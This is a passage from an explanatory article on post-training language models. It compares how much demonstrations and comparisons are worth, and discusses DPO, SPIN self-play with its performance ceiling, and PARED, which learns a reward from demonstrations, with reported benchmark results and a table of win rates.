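These results still don't reliably show how many comparisons a demonstration is worth. Each comparison in DPO includes a preferred answer, which the model can partly learn from as if it were a demonstration. All the models had under 10 billion parameters, and some of the data came from GPT-4o, which also judged the answers on two of the four tasks. The comparisons were fixed in advance, and the experiments used no reward model and no new labels on the model's own answers.

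A clean test would run the full three-step recipe with different amounts of human demonstrations and comparisons and count the hours spent on each, but no such study seems to exist for language models. Common practice is weak evidence because it also depends on convenience. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), for example, attributes the popularity of preference data largely to how easily annotation projects can scale it up.

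### Self-play and the limit of automatic labels

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, replace human comparisons with automatic ones. (This is not the Chen who developed SSRR.) Their method, SPIN, starts from a model fine-tuned on demonstrations. The model writes an answer to each prompt in the dataset, and SPIN labels the dataset's answer as better. SPIN then trains the model with the DPO loss and repeats the process with new answers from the improved model.

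SPIN's labels follow the same rule as the automatic labels in the 2018 Atari work. But the Atari program made its labels once, from the agent's early play, and mixed them with an annotator's comparisons. SPIN makes new labels in every round and uses no other comparisons, so it never has a label that ranks one of the model's answers above the demonstration.

Chen and colleagues prove that, if the network can represent the dataset's distribution of answers, training settles only when the model reproduces that distribution. At that point nothing distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones. Before then, an ideal update from model $p_t$ gives

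$$p_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto p_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{p_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose 40% of the dataset's answers to a question admit uncertainty, but only 10% of the model's do. With β = 2, the model's share rises to 21% after one round and 30% after two, and then approaches 40%. Even if admitting uncertainty were always the better answer, the reward would not push the model's share above 40%. The team acknowledge that a fixed set of human answers puts a "ceiling" on performance.

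SPIN raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2. The first two rounds added 2.7 and 1.3 points, and the next two added about one point in total. From the second round on, the SPIN model scored higher than a model trained from the same starting point on about 62,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4. On these benchmarks, SPIN's automatic labels therefore replaced a large set of comparisons, although those comparisons were not labelled by humans.

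OpenAI models wrote the dialogues in the experiment's dataset, so the experiment doesn't test whether SPIN can surpass people. The benchmark results don't show that SPIN surpassed those models either, because the gains are relative to the starting model and the DPO model.

### Rewards learned from demonstrations alone

Other methods learn an explicit reward from demonstrations. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) trains a reward model and a policy together and reports better results than supervised fine-tuning on public benchmarks. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes this kind of training, which works much like GAIL. The reward model learns to tell expert answers from the policy's own, and the policy is again trained to match the demonstrator.

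*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) bases the reward on only eight features of an answer, including its length, its topics and another model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. Its method, PARED, trains a simple classifier to distinguish demonstrations from the policy's answers and rewards answers that look like demonstrations. GPT-5.1, rather than people, wrote the demonstrations, with separate answers for adults and children.

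The table shows how often a language model judge preferred each trained model to the one it started from, excluding ties. The DPO runs used automatic labels that always marked GPT-5.1's answer as better.

| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| DPO with automatic labels | 46.9% | not reported |
| PARED | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO with automatic labels | 82.0% | not reported |
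| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |

With 4,000 demonstrations, PARED improved on fine-tuning by about seven points, so the model learned more from the same demonstrations when it also learned a reward from them. Automatic labels did not help without fine-tuning first. With 500 demonstrations, PARED did better than fine-tuning even when it started from the original model, although the margins of error overlap slightly.

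PARED needs no comparisons for the task itself, but it depends on helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another model, which was probably trained on preference data. When Wiliński and colleagues skipped fine-tuning and used those two scores directly as the reward, the model won 72.4% of the time, about the same as PARED's 72.1%. The learned reward did better only after fine-tuning, when using the scores directly gave a win rate of 73.8%.

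The classifier was better at recognising a demonstration than at choosing between answers from one model. In a test with another model, GPT-OSS-20B, the classifier scored a random demonstration above a random model answer 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. But when it picked the best of 16 answers from that model, the judge preferred the classifier's choice to a random alternative only 58% of the time.

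The classifier's training data always includes answers from the starting model as well as recent ones, so the reward could push the policy past GPT-5.1 on some features, such as helpfulness score. The judge compared each policy only with its starting model, so the win rates don't show whether any policy wrote better answers than GPT-5.1.
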